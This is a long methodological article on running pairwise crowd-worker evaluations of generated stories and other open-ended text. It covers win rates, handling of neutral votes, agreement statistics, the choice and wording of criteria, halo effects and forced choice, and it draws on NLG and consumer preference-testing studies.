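# Pairwise human evaluation of open-ended text by crowd workers

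## What a pairwise crowd evaluation is and how it is usually run

A pairwise crowd evaluation is a study that compares two text-writing systems by showing people one text from each and asking which is better. The systems may be any two models or methods, such as different language models or one model with two settings. The judges are workers whom researchers recruit and pay through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Researchers use the method mostly for open-ended writing, such as stories, poems and long answers, where many texts could be good responses to the same request.

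Suppose a research group has built a story-writing system, A, and wants to know whether it is better than an older one, B. The group picks 100 prompts for the systems to write from. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, quote a typical prompt from a Reddit forum for story ideas, in which ten legendary dentists review every toothpaste and the reader is the tenth, on the run from the other nine. Each system writes one story for every prompt, and the two stories for the same prompt form a pair.

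The group then recruits 15 workers and gives each of them 20 pairs. That makes 300 readings, three for every pair. The worker sees the prompt and the two stories, with nothing to reveal which system wrote which, and answers one question for each criterion, meaning each quality the study asks about. For relevance the question might be "Which story fits the prompt better?" and for coherence "Which story hangs together better?" The worker can choose either story or a neutral option such as "no preference". One worker's answer about one pair on one criterion is a vote, so every criterion collects 300 votes. On coherence they fall like this:

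| Vote on coherence | Votes | Share of all 300 votes | Share of the 240 decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 138 | 46% | 57.5% |
| For B | 102 | 34% | 42.5% |
| Neutral | 60 | 20% | – |

A decisive vote is a vote for one of the two stories. A's win rate is its share of the votes, which depends on how the group counts the 60 neutral ones. It is 46% if they stay in the total, 57.5% if the group drops them, and 56% if the group splits each one evenly between the two stories. The preference margin is the win rate among decisive votes minus one half, or 7.5 percentage points here.

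### Why researchers ask people

A program can mark a sum by checking it against the right answer, but a story has no single right answer. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) point out in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a survey of 68 papers, that a story can be coherent and engaging even if it differs entirely from the reference text researchers compare it with.

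The traditional automatic scores still need a model answer. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which comes from summarization, count the words and short runs of words that an output shares with a human-written reference text. BLEU mainly measures how much of the output appears in the reference, and ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Of two good stories about the dentists, one might open with a chase across a factory roof and the other with a confession in a waiting room. They would share few phrases, so if one served as the reference, the other would score badly. A garbled story that happened to reuse the reference's wording would score higher. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) describe both failures in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* and note that comparison with a reference becomes less reliable the more open-ended the task is.

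*What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024) compared automatic scores with human ratings on OpenMEVA, a benchmark for story evaluation, and found very low correlations for BLEU and ROUGE. Some scores trained on human judgements did well, but people must first collect those judgements. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers still used BLEU and ROUGE as primary indicators, even as the field moved towards open-ended tasks.

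The obvious alternative today is to use another language model as the judge. According to Yang and colleagues, fewer than 1% of papers did this before 2023 and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the model's judgments against people's. This check is important for stories because Liu and colleagues report only low to moderate alignment between model and human judgments, with large differences between criteria. A group that plans to automate its judging therefore still needs some reliable human votes.

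### Four statistical terms

A split of 138 to 102 could come from a real difference between the systems or from the particular workers and prompts the group happened to sample. The null hypothesis is that there is no real difference, so a worker who picks one of the two stories is as likely to pick A's as B's.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. It is not the probability that the two systems are equally good. In the example, it is roughly the chance that 240 tosses of a fair coin would split 138 to 102 or more unevenly, in either direction. The comparison is approximate because coin tosses are independent, while these votes are not quite independent, since each worker cast up to 20 of them. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against the null hypothesis.

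A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, produced by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. A win rate of 57.5% with an interval from 51% to 64% is a much weaker finding than the same win rate with an interval from 56% to 59%.

Chance-corrected agreement measures how often workers give the same answer about the same pair, beyond what guessing would produce. If workers chose blindly in the proportions of the table above, two of them would still match 37% of the time (0.46² + 0.34² + 0.20²). The statistic called kappa subtracts this:

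kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two workers who read the same pair gave the same answer half the time, and chance agreement were 0.37, kappa would be (0.50 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.21. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two judges and Fleiss' kappa is for more. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but is calculated from disagreements. It can be computed when some answers are missing, and it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

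Kappa behaves oddly when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because chance agreement is then very high too. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a model should apply what it remembers of a user's preferences, two annotators agreed on all 400 judgements of one question, always giving the same answer, so kappa was undefined. Their agreement on the common answer was no evidence of how they would judge exceptions.

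### Comparing two texts or rating each one

The main alternative to pairwise comparison is rating. Each worker reads one story and rates its coherence from 1 to 5 on a Likert scale, and researchers compare the two systems' average ratings. Each story gets its own score, and adding a third system only requires ratings for that system's stories.

Workers use rating scales inconsistently. One may give a 4 to a story that another would give a 3, and a worker who has just read ten incoherent stories may be generous to the eleventh. Karpinska and colleagues encountered this problem with crowd workers, who rated machine-written stories about as highly as human-written ones until they saw the two together. Comparing two stories doesn't require a shared scale, so a strict worker and a lenient one can both see that the first is more coherent than the second.

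However, a pairwise comparison doesn't show how good either system is in absolute terms. The vote could be 138 to 102 whether both systems wrote near-gibberish, with A's slightly less bad, or both wrote publishable fiction. A plain vote also doesn't record the size of the gap within a pair, since a narrow preference and an overwhelming one each count once. The number of possible match-ups also grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 match-ups, although a statistical method such as the Bradley–Terry model can rank them all from only some of these.

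*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether comparing translations makes people judge them more consistently. Professional translators judged news translations from Chinese into English and from English into German in three ways. Under the field's standard method, they read one translation at a time and marked each error, labelling it by type and severity, and the errors added up to a penalty score. In the second condition, they marked errors in the same way but saw two translations of the passage side by side. In the simplest condition, they marked no errors and chose the better of two translations, with five options from "much better" on one side through "about the same" to "much better" on the other. The same three translators judged each translation in all three conditions.

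| Result in Song and colleagues | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, better one picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.36% | 16.55% | 18.55% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.92% | 11.54% | 16.15% |
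| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Song and colleagues conclude that comparative judgement improves agreement. Agreement rose in every comparison they report, but only slightly in the condition most like a crowd vote. Simply picking the better translation raised alpha by 0.02 for one language pair and by less than 0.01 for the other, and they concede in their limitations section that side-by-side judging did not significantly raise agreement among their experts. The one large gain, in English–German, came from marking errors while comparing translations. Picking the better translation without marking errors was clearly faster.

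Plain picking also produced nearly the same final ranking as the two error-marking methods. The study covered five pairs of systems in each language direction, and all three methods ranked the better system first in nine of the ten pairs. In the remaining pair, both error-marking methods scored one system higher (p-values of 0.029 and 0.014), while plain picking slightly favoured the other, with no real evidence for either (p-value of 0.258). Song and colleagues attribute this to the high number of ties. Translators who only had to choose often saw no difference between two good translations when the error counts showed a small one.

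These results from translation may not hold for stories. Gehrmann and colleagues raise a similar concern, that researchers run most studies of evaluation methods on translation and summarization and then assume the findings hold elsewhere.

 

Song and colleagues' study differs from a crowd evaluation of stories in several ways. In their single-text condition, trained translators marked errors, rather than crowd workers giving ratings from 1 to 5. A translation can also be checked against its source text, but a story has no source. Length may matter most. The passages averaged 32 English words in one language direction and 72 in the other, and in the side-by-side conditions translators agreed best on the shortest ones. A worker comparing two stories has to hold several hundred words in mind. However, Song and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that comparison might help crowd workers more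 than it helped their experts.

As with translation, annotators judging the aesthetic qualities of images agreed more when they compared than when they rated. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), they both rated each image on a five-level scale and chose between two images. To compare the two methods, the study converted the ratings into choices, with the higher-rated image as the winner. Over the same 612 pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for choices derived from ratings. The gain is modest, and two images are much quicker to compare than two stories. Comparison probably makes workers somewhat more consistent on stories too, but these studies give no good estimate of how much.

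Some researchers now combine the designs. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a protocol for judging translations, shows annotators several translations of a passage on one screen. They mark errors and then score each translation from 0% to 100%, using written descriptions of what the scores mean. This lets annotators compare the translations directly, and researchers can still tell from the scores whether any of them is good.

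### Usual practice

Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk workers to judge open-ended English text. Workers rated text on a 5-point scale in 24 papers and ranked two or more outputs in 23, with a few papers counted under both. The papers used from 2 to 11 workers per item and from 12 to 1,000 items. The most common choices were three workers per item (16 papers) and 100 items (14 papers), which is why the invented study has three votes on each of 100 pairs.

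Many of the papers left out details needed to judge or repeat the study. Karpinska and colleagues found that, of the 45 papers, 32 did not report the qualifications required of workers, 35 did not report pay, and 14 did not report the number of workers. All 45 evaluated English text, but only 11 mentioned a language test or a restriction to English-speaking countries.

Story researchers still use both designs. In one study surveyed by Liu and colleagues, crowd workers rated 1,056 stories on six criteria with 5-point scales. In another, readers ranked alternative endings for 120 narratives. BookWorld, a system in the same survey that simulates characters' actions before turning them into prose, had a win rate of 75.36% over baseline methods in pairwise comparisons, though Liu and colleagues do not say how ties were treated. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), a paper on story generation,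 used ratings and head-to-head comparisons in separate studies with paid native English speakers.

The invented study's layout is also used, almost unchanged, outside fiction. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) showed Prolific workers a user's query with two computer-generated interfaces and asked them to choose a winner or a tie on seven criteria and on overall quality. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority answer became the verdict. Fleiss' kappa was 0.525, well above the agreement figures for translation. Taking a majority is common but discards information, because a pair with three votes for A and a pair with two for A and one for B both count as one win for A.

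*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) is a larger study, of answers that draw on retrieved documents. It used pairwise judgements for their reliability, after checking that choice in a pilot with single texts. Five workers judged each pair, and the study collected 47,320 judgements on seven criteria.

A less common variant collects preferences while people write. In *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Clark and Smith, 2021), people wrote a short story while two models each suggested how to continue it. The writer's choice of suggestion served as the vote, and the writer's edits to it gave some indication of what was wrong with it.

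Reporting remains patchy. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers on long-form text generation from conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their collection is broader than the earlier survey's because the judges include students, experts and sometimes the papers' own authors. Pairwise comparison and Likert ratings each appeared in 22% of papers. The most common number of judges was again three, and the median sample was 170 items. Only 29% of papers gave any information about pay, 46% reported agreement between judges, and 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or p-values. None used a power analysis, which calculates how many votes a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

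## Choosing the criteria and wording the questions

In the invented study, workers judge relevance and coherence, but the group could have asked about many other qualities. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) reviewed the criteria used in earlier story research and found no agreed list. Some researchers asked about fluency, others about creativity, faithfulness, logicality or narrative flow, and several of these terms meant much the same thing. Most studies used only two or three criteria.

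### Five common criteria

To measure relevance, Chhun and colleagues had workers rate "how well the story matches its prompt" from 1 (no relationship at all) to 5 (an exact match). A relevance question is worth asking when the prompt contains instructions, as the dentist prompt does, but is less useful when both systems only continue the same opening sentence.

Coherence is how well the parts of a story fit together. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring the Reader*, asked which story's sentences "make more sense given sentences before and after them". To assess the coherence of the whole story, they also asked which one better follows a single topic. A story can do well on the first question and badly on the second if each sentence follows from the last but the ending is unrelated to the beginning.

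To compare grammar, Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Goal-Directed Story Generation*, asked workers which of two stories better fit the description "This story exhibits correct grammar". Peng and colleagues asked about "more fluent language", which also covers how easily the story reads. Both studies used GPT-2, a small early language model that made many grammatical mistakes. Current models make few, so workers comparing the grammar of two of them would probably give mostly neutral votes.

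To measure interest or enjoyment, Ammanabrolu, Cheung and colleagues (2021) asked "Which story is more enjoyable?" in *Automated Storytelling via Causal, Commonsense Plot Ordering*. The corresponding criterion in Chhun and colleagues is engagement, which workers rated 1 if the story was boring and 5 if it left them wishing for a sequel.

An overall question asks the worker to weigh all of a text's qualities together. Ammanabrolu and colleagues asked which story was "of higher quality", while *Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) asked for an overall preference. These questions differ slightly, because a reader can judge a bleak literary story to be of higher quality and still prefer an adventure story.

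### Four sets of questions

The four studies in the table each had a different purpose. Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested C2PO, a system that fills the gaps between a few fixed plot points with events that follow by common sense. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tried to steer stories towards a required kind of ending. Chhun and colleagues built HANNA, a collection of rated stories for checking automatic scores. Huot and colleagues tested a system in which several language-model agents plan and write different parts of a story.

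| | Ammanabrolu and colleagues (C2PO) | Alabdulkarim and colleagues (goal-directed stories) | Chhun and colleagues (HANNA) | Huot and colleagues (Agents' Room) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Pairs | Pairs | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Pairs |
| Judges | 351 Mechanical Turk workers | 64 Prolific workers | Mechanical Turk workers, three per story | Writers and people with related degrees |
| Following the prompt | – | – | Relevance | – |
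| Coherence | Plausible order of events; sentences that make sense in context; a single plot | Plausible order of events; sentences that make sense in context | Coherence | Plot |
| Language | – | Grammar; avoiding repetition | – | Language use |
| Interest and content | Enjoyment; fit to the genre | – | Empathy, surprise, engagement, complexity | Creativity, development |
| Overall | Higher quality | – | – | Overall preference |

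The C2PO study didn't ask about relevance, which makes sense because its systems all worked from the same plot points. Other gaps limit what a study can show. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report results on "overall story quality" in their abstract, but none of their four questions asked about it, and a story could win on all four without being the one readers preferred overall.

Each criterion in Agents' Room combines several questions. Under creativity, for example, judges considered whether a story had engaging characters, avoided clichés, and included original elements from outside the prompt. A story with an original premise but stock characters does well on one part and badly on another, and the vote doesn't show which part decided it. This may matter less with trained writers, who are used to weighing such things together, than with crowd workers.

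### Replacing "coherence" with narrower questions

Alabdulkarim and colleagues used questions about plausible order and neighbouring sentences as surrogates for coherence. They avoided asking about coherence directly because judges interpret it in different ways. One worker may take it to mean that the plot makes sense, and another that the prose flows smoothly.

The HANNA ratings give this worry some support. Chhun and colleagues described every level of their coherence scale in words, yet the reliability of three workers' average rating was only 0.29 for coherence, compared with 0.56 for complexity (1 would be perfect). Workers could judge complexity partly by counting, because whether a story got a 3, 4 or 5 depended on how many features it had from a list that included an intricate plot and realistic characters. That may explain the difference, although the 95% interval for coherence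 was wide (0.10 to 0.48) and just reached the one for complexity (0.48 to 0.63).

Narrow questions can also reveal where a system improved and where it got worse. Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained one version of GPT-2 with rewards for moving a story towards its required ending, and compared it with a version that had no such training. For stories that had to end in a discovery, workers voted like this:

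| Criterion | For the reward-trained version | For the version without rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids repetition | 62.5% | 25.8% |
| Grammar | 16.1% | 51.6% |
| Plausible order | 22.6% | 48.4% |
| Sentences make sense in context | 16.1% | 54.8% |

The remaining votes were neutral. A question about overall quality might have shown that the training made the stories worse, but not that it reduced repetition. However, each percentage is based on only about 32 votes, because 64 workers judged five pairs each across ten match-ups.

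A story can satisfy a surrogate criterion and still fail at what the researchers care about. In one of C2PO's mysteries, Holmes spots some trouser knees, wants to clean up, takes a shower and gets ready to walk to the store. Each step could plausibly follow the one before, but Holmes is no longer working on the case. Ammanabrolu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also asking about a single plot. None of their three coherence questions directly addresses factual contradictions, such as a character who starts as an only child and later phones her sister. A worker who takes the questions literally might also mark down a good mystery that shows the body before the murder, because the events are out of order.

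A group that cares about coherence as a whole can therefore reasonably either ask two or three narrow questions and accept the extra work, or ask one broad question with a definition, such as "Which story makes more sense from beginning to end, without contradictions or events that come from nowhere?"

### Why a liked story tends to win on everything

Ratings on different criteria can be correlated even when the criteria are chosen not to overlap. Chhun and colleagues chose six criteria to be non-redundant, then measured the correlation between them using Kendall's tau on the ten machine-written stories for each prompt. Tau is 1 if the ratings on two criteria put the stories in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.41 over all pairs of criteria, and ranged from 0.16 for relevance and surprise to 0.62 for coherence and engagement.

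Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.62 means roughly that the more coherent of two stories was also the more engaging about 81% of the time. For relevance and surprise, the figure is 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The criteria correlated more strongly when scores were averaged by system, so a system that did well on one criterion usually did well on the rest.

Part of the correlation between criteria is real, because a confusing story is hard to enjoy and a system that writes better plots may also write better sentences. But part of it may be a halo effect, in which a worker forms a general liking for one story and favours it on every question. Researchers can't separate the two explanations using the votes alone.

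Peng and colleagues compared an earlier system with their own, CAST, which checks that each new sentence follows from the characters' goals and circumstances. On single-character stories, CAST took 92% of the votes for making sense, 86% for single topic, 87% for enjoyment and 87% for fluency. They report that the four criteria were highly correlated and say that the stories were more enjoyable and fluent because they were coherent. That is plausible for enjoyment, but fluency was supposed to cover readability and grammar, and a coherent plot doesn't improve grammar. If workers judged CAST's stories more fluent because they were coherent, the fluency question partly measured coherence again.

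The C2PO study shows that workers can prefer a system on some criteria but not on others. Ammanabrolu and colleagues compared C2PO with Hierarchical Fusion, an older system designed for storytelling. In both mysteries and fairy tales, workers significantly preferred C2PO on all three coherence questions and on overall quality, but not on enjoyment or fit to the genre. The study may have missed a small difference in enjoyment, but the results suggest that these workers judged quality more by whether the story made sense than by whether they liked it. Even so, the coherence questions correlated with overall quality at between 0.5 and 0.6.

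So a study that reports wins on four criteria has usually found less than four separate pieces of evidence.

### Measuring the dependence

In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (August 2026), Li and Chaturvedi tried to measure how far a judge's score on one criterion depends on the others. Their judges were language models that scored one text at a time, so the results apply only indirectly to crowd workers' votes on pairs.

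Their measure, CorrGap, uses texts that people have already rated on several criteria. To test engagement, for example, they group stories by their human engagement score and split each group in half. One half holds the stories whose standing on engagement is closest to their average standing on the other criteria, and the other holds those where the two differ most, such as a gripping story that makes little sense. They then combine the first halves into one pool and the second halves into another. A judge that looks only at engagement should match the human ratings about equally well in both pools, while one swayed by the other qualities will do worse in the second. CorrGap is the difference between the judge's correlations with the human ratings in the two pools.

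Li and Chaturvedi applied this to ten language models and three scoring methods, on news summaries, conversations, summaries of reviews and the HANNA stories. On HANNA, each of the 24 combinations they ran had a statistically significant gap for at least one of the six criteria. For three of the larger open models, the average gap was about 0.05 for relevance and coherence, 0.06 for empathy, 0.12 for surprise, 0.15 for complexity and 0.18 for engagement. The engagement gap is large, given that the overall correlation between these models' scores and people's scores on HANNA was only about 0.3.

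They also tested several remedies. The table gives the average gap over all four kinds of text.

| Method in Li and Chaturvedi | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion per request | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| One per request, told to ignore the others | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| All criteria in one request | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| DimCheck | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.139 |

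Telling the model to ignore the other criteria made almost no difference. The paper's own method, DimCheck, deletes remarks about other criteria from the model's written reasoning and then has it score the text again. This reduced the gap for all three models, but most of it remained.

The first row is the most useful for a crowd study. Each request covered a single criterion, so earlier answers could not have influenced the score, but the dependence still appeared. If people behave similarly, putting each question on its own page won't remove the dependence, because some of it comes from the story itself. People also remember their recent answers, which could add to it.

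It is less clear whether people behave similarly. Li and Chaturvedi found that human raters agreed about equally well in both halves of the texts, and took this as a sign that the other criteria had little effect on them. I would also expect equal agreement from a strong halo effect that pulled every rater in the same direction.

 The check is therefore weak evidence that people are immune.

None of these studies tested how question order affects human readers. The cautious approach is to put the most important question first, where no earlier answer can affect it, and to randomize the order of the rest for each worker. Assigning each criterion to different workers would prevent answers on one criterion from affecting answers on another, but every worker would have to read the stories, so with two criteria the hypothetical study would need 600 readings instead of 300.

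### A pair that splits the criteria

Suppose that for the dentist prompt, system A writes about a lighthouse keeper who finds letters on the beach in her own handwriting, each dated a week ahead. The story is gripping and never contradicts itself, but there isn't a dentist in it. System B writes about the tenth dentist, who leaves town, sleeps at a motel, sees one of the other nine in a car park and drives on. It follows the prompt and makes sense, and it is very dull. Three workers vote:

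| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which story fits the prompt better? | B | B | B |
| Which story hangs together better? | A | Neutral | B |
| Which story do you prefer overall? | A | A | B |

Workers prefer B on relevance and A overall, and they rate the two equal on coherence. These results are compatible because the better choice depends on the purpose. A tool that has to follow a writer's instructions should do so closely, which favors B, even though a magazine that just wants good stories would choose A.

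The coherence votes are more of a problem. Worker 1 thought the letters made for a tighter plot, and worker 2 found nothing wrong with either story. Worker 3 reasoned that a story without dentists makes no sense as a response to this prompt, which turns the coherence vote into a second vote on relevance. To prevent this, Chhun and colleagues told workers that ignoring the prompt should lower only the relevance score, and threatened to reject work that gave a 1 on everything because the story ignored the prompt. Relevance was only weakly related to their other criteria, but they had no comparison group without the instruction, so its effect is unknown. The invented group could also hide the prompt until the worker has answered the coherence question.

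The pair also shows what can happen when a criterion is missing. The lighthouse story could win on all four of the specific criteria in Agents' Room, because none of them covers following the prompt. A judge could penalize the story for leaving out the dentists only in the overall preference.

### Settling the questions before the study

Before collecting any votes, the group should choose one primary criterion for deciding whether A beat B. Otherwise it could ask five questions and base its conclusion on whichever result is best, which gives it five chances of a lucky result and calls for a statistical correction. For example, the comparison of C2PO with Hierarchical Fusion was a success if overall quality is the primary criterion, but it found no significant difference in enjoyment.

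The primary criterion should match the claim the group wants to make. If the claim is that A writes more coherent stories, the primary criterion is coherence, and relevance is secondary. If the claim is simply that A is better, an overall question fits, but the group won't know what "better" meant to each worker. The group should also report the secondary results, including any that A lost, since they help to explain the main one.

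A pilot with a few workers can show whether they apply the definitions as intended. It should include some pairs like the lighthouse and the dentist, where the criteria should favor different texts, and workers should explain their votes. Alabdulkarim and colleagues required written explanations in their main studies, as did Peng and colleagues. If a pilot worker explains a coherence vote with "it wasn't about dentists," the group should rewrite the question. Once the wording is final, the group should discard the pilot votes and collect new ones, because the pilot workers were answering different questions.

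If the overall question comes first, workers give their reaction before the specific questions can influence it. A worker who has just been asked about grammar and plausible order may give those more weight than an ordinary reader would, and forget that one story was funny. But a worker who answers the overall question first may then answer the specific questions to match that choice.

Asking the overall question last keeps it from influencing the answers to the specific questions. Every worker has also considered the same qualities before deciding, which may make the overall votes more careful and consistent. But workers may then do little more than tally their earlier answers.

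The question about the primary criterion should come first, so an overall question should come first if it is primary and last if it isn't. In the invented study, the order would be coherence, relevance, then any overall question. A group that is unsure which order to use can give each order to half its workers and compare the results, but this would detect only a large effect. With about 120 decisive votes in each half, A's win rate would have to differ by about 13 percentage points between the two orders to reach a p-value of 0.05.

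## Whether to offer a neutral option

In the invented study, 60 of the 300 votes on coherence are neutral. Workers choose a neutral option for several reasons, some of which have little to do with the stories, so the group can't assume these votes show that A and B were often equally coherent.

### What a neutral vote can mean

Suppose four workers each give a neutral vote on coherence, for different reasons. Ana read two stories about the runaway dentist and noticed no difference in coherence. Ben noticed that A's story had a tight plot but contradicted itself about the number of dentists, while B's was consistent but wandered, and he couldn't decide which fault was worse. Carla found both stories incoherent and didn't want to reward either. Dev was on the eighteenth pair of twenty, had skimmed both stories and wanted to finish.

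Only Ana's vote is good evidence that the two stories were equally coherent. Ben would have chosen one story if the group had asked about contradictions. Carla's vote suggests that both systems did poorly, and Dev's vote is evidence about Dev as a rater rather than about the stories.

*Comparison of Consumer Panels in Paired Preference Test. II* reports a similar mixture in a toothpaste test. In the national panel, 26.1% of people voted for neither toothpaste, slightly more than the 25.3% who preferred one of the two brands. Their response sheets showed that the adults had noticed no difference between the toothpastes, while the children had given no information.

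It also matters whether workers vote neutral on the same pairs. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) distinguishes ties from disagreement. If all three workers vote neutral on a pair, they are all indifferent. If one votes for A, one for B and one neutral, the votes are just as evenly balanced, but two workers have conflicting preferences. Xu and colleagues also distinguish options that are roughly equivalent, as the stories are for Ana, from options that are incomparable, as they are for Ben. Fixing one clumsy transition in A's story might be enough to win Ana's vote, but Ben would probably still be unable to choose.

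### Wording the label

The label on the neutral option determines which of these workers can use it honestly.

| Label | Who can choose it honestly | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally good" | Ana | Carla has no accurate answer, so she may choose it anyway or pick a story at random |
| "No preference" | Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev | Which of the four reasons applied |
| "Both bad or cannot judge" | Carla and Ben | Whether the stories failed or the worker couldn't decide |

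Chen, Pan and Li (2025) offered a single neutral option in their evaluation of StoryBox, a system that simulates several days in its characters' lives and turns the events into a long story. The 78 participants compared its stories with those of other systems on six criteria. For each criterion, they chose a story or marked the two as equivalent if they could determine no preference. This option doesn't distinguish readers who judged the stories equivalent from readers who couldn't decide. StoryBox's stories average about 12,000 words, so a reader could easily lose track of a plot, be unable to decide, and follow the instructions by marking two very different stories as equivalent.

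Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, used two neutral labels. They had annotators compare pairs of answers to reasoning questions, with the correct answer shown, to check an automatic scorer. Annotators could choose A, B, "tie" for two equally good answers, or "both bad / cannot judge". Over 1,500 comparisons, 36.5% of the votes were ties and 8.3% were "both bad / cannot judge". A single "no preference" option would have combined these into about 45% neutral votes, and the study couldn't have separated the ties from the pairs that were bad or impossible to judge.

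Sun and colleagues then merged the two labels again, counting each neutral vote as half a win for both systems. This suited their purpose of checking whether people and the scorer ranked the systems in the same order. In a study of story quality, merging the labels would lose useful information. If 50 of the 60 neutral votes on coherence meant "both incoherent", the group would learn that in one reading out of six, neither system had produced a coherent story. Even that would understate the problem, because a worker who finds both stories bad may still vote for the slightly better one.

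### The argument for forcing a choice

Researchers can instead offer no neutral option. In its standard for paired preference tests of consumer products, the standards organisation ASTM describes a forced choice as having to pick a sample even if the pick is random. If researchers don't force a choice, ASTM tells them to include a "no preference" option and handle the data differently.

If workers must choose, every vote favours one story, so the invented group would have 300 decisive votes on coherence instead of 240. Some of the extra 60 would probably be informative, because a worker may lean slightly towards one story without being confident enough to say so, and slight leanings add up over many votes. Song and colleagues' translators, for example, seem to have marked pairs as ties when they could have detected small differences with more effort.

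Forced choice also prevents inattentive workers from clicking "no preference" and moving on. However, it doesn't make them read the texts, and they can click A or B just as quickly. Researchers may even be worse off, since a worker who clicks at random is harder to spot than one who gives 20 neutral votes in a row.

Forcing workers to choose often gives a different win rate from offering a neutral option and dropping the neutral votes. Odesky (1967) claimed that the two would match in product tests, because people who vote neutral would, if forced, split between the two products in the same proportions as everyone else. Angulo and O'Mahony (2005) tested this claim in *The Paired Preference Test and the "No Preference" Option* and found that it was commonly false.

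The invented study shows how much can depend on it. The 60 neutral voters could divide in many ways if the group forced them to choose:

| How the 60 neutral voters divide | Total for A | Total for B | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same proportions as the others, as Odesky claimed | about 172 | about 128 | 57.5% |
| Evenly, as if by coin toss | 168 | 132 | 56% |
| Two to one for B | 158 | 142 | 52.7% |

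The workers who hesitated may well choose B more often than A. Perhaps A's plots are livelier but a little harder to follow, and these workers cared most about following them.

### The argument against forcing a choice

One objection to forcing a choice is that some votes will be arbitrary. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on product testing, warns that when people can't tell two products apart, their choices come from chance and bias the result. Suppose 60% of readers can tell which story is more coherent, and 70% of those favour A. If the remaining readers choose at random, A's win rate is 62%. That is a fair estimate of how all readers would vote if forced to choose, but it understates the preference among readers who noticed a difference.

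The group also couldn't tell from the 62% how many readers had noticed a difference. It would get the same figure if every reader noticed one and 62% of them favoured A. A forced 50–50 result is even more ambiguous, because it could come from readers with no preference or from readers split evenly between two strong preferences.

*Measuring Simple Preferences* compares test formats that detect guessing by repeating the trial, for example by having each person compare the same two products four times. Someone who picks blindly will choose the same product in all four trials only one time in eight, so a guesser's choices will usually be inconsistent. This works for products in unmarked cups but wouldn't work well for stories, because a worker who sees the same pair again will recognise it and can repeat the earlier answer.

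Forced choice suits a group that must pick one of two systems and only wants to know which one readers would choose. For most research claims, I would rather know how many readers had no preference.

### Preferences between identical samples

A neutral option reveals only part of the indifference, because many people with no preference don't choose it. Food researchers have measured this with placebo pairs, in which the two samples are as close to identical as the researchers can make them.

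Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave paired preference tests to more than 2,000 consumers. In the main experiments, people compared two samples of the same potato chips and had a single "no preference" option. Only about 30% chose it, wherever it appeared on the response sheet, and the rest stated a preference. Korean consumers used the neutral option even less than American ones.

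*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) also found that a majority of people reported a false preference, in tests with potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. Asking people how much they liked each sample, instead of which they preferred, reduced false preferences only slightly. In a conference study, *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2015), 100 consumers compared drinks and chips with slightly different amounts of sugar or salt. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in each of three test formats. Some people consistently expressed one preference in one format and a different one in another.

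One explanation is that people who are given two samples and asked "Which do you prefer?" may reasonably assume that the samples differ. Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, tried to reverse this expectation with unusual instructions and questions. They report that excluding everyone who states a preference on a placebo pair normally leaves only about 20–35% of consumers. With the new instructions, 80–90% remained, which suggests that the question itself produces many false preferences. But such strong instructions might also persuade people with a real but slight preference not to report it.

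Jeon and colleagues also found that neutral votes rose to as much as 60% when they offered two or three kinds of "no preference". Following the advice to separate "equally good" from "both bad" makes each neutral vote easier to interpret, but it may also attract votes from people who would otherwise have picked a side. The group therefore shouldn't compare its share of neutral votes with that of a study that offered a different number of neutral options.

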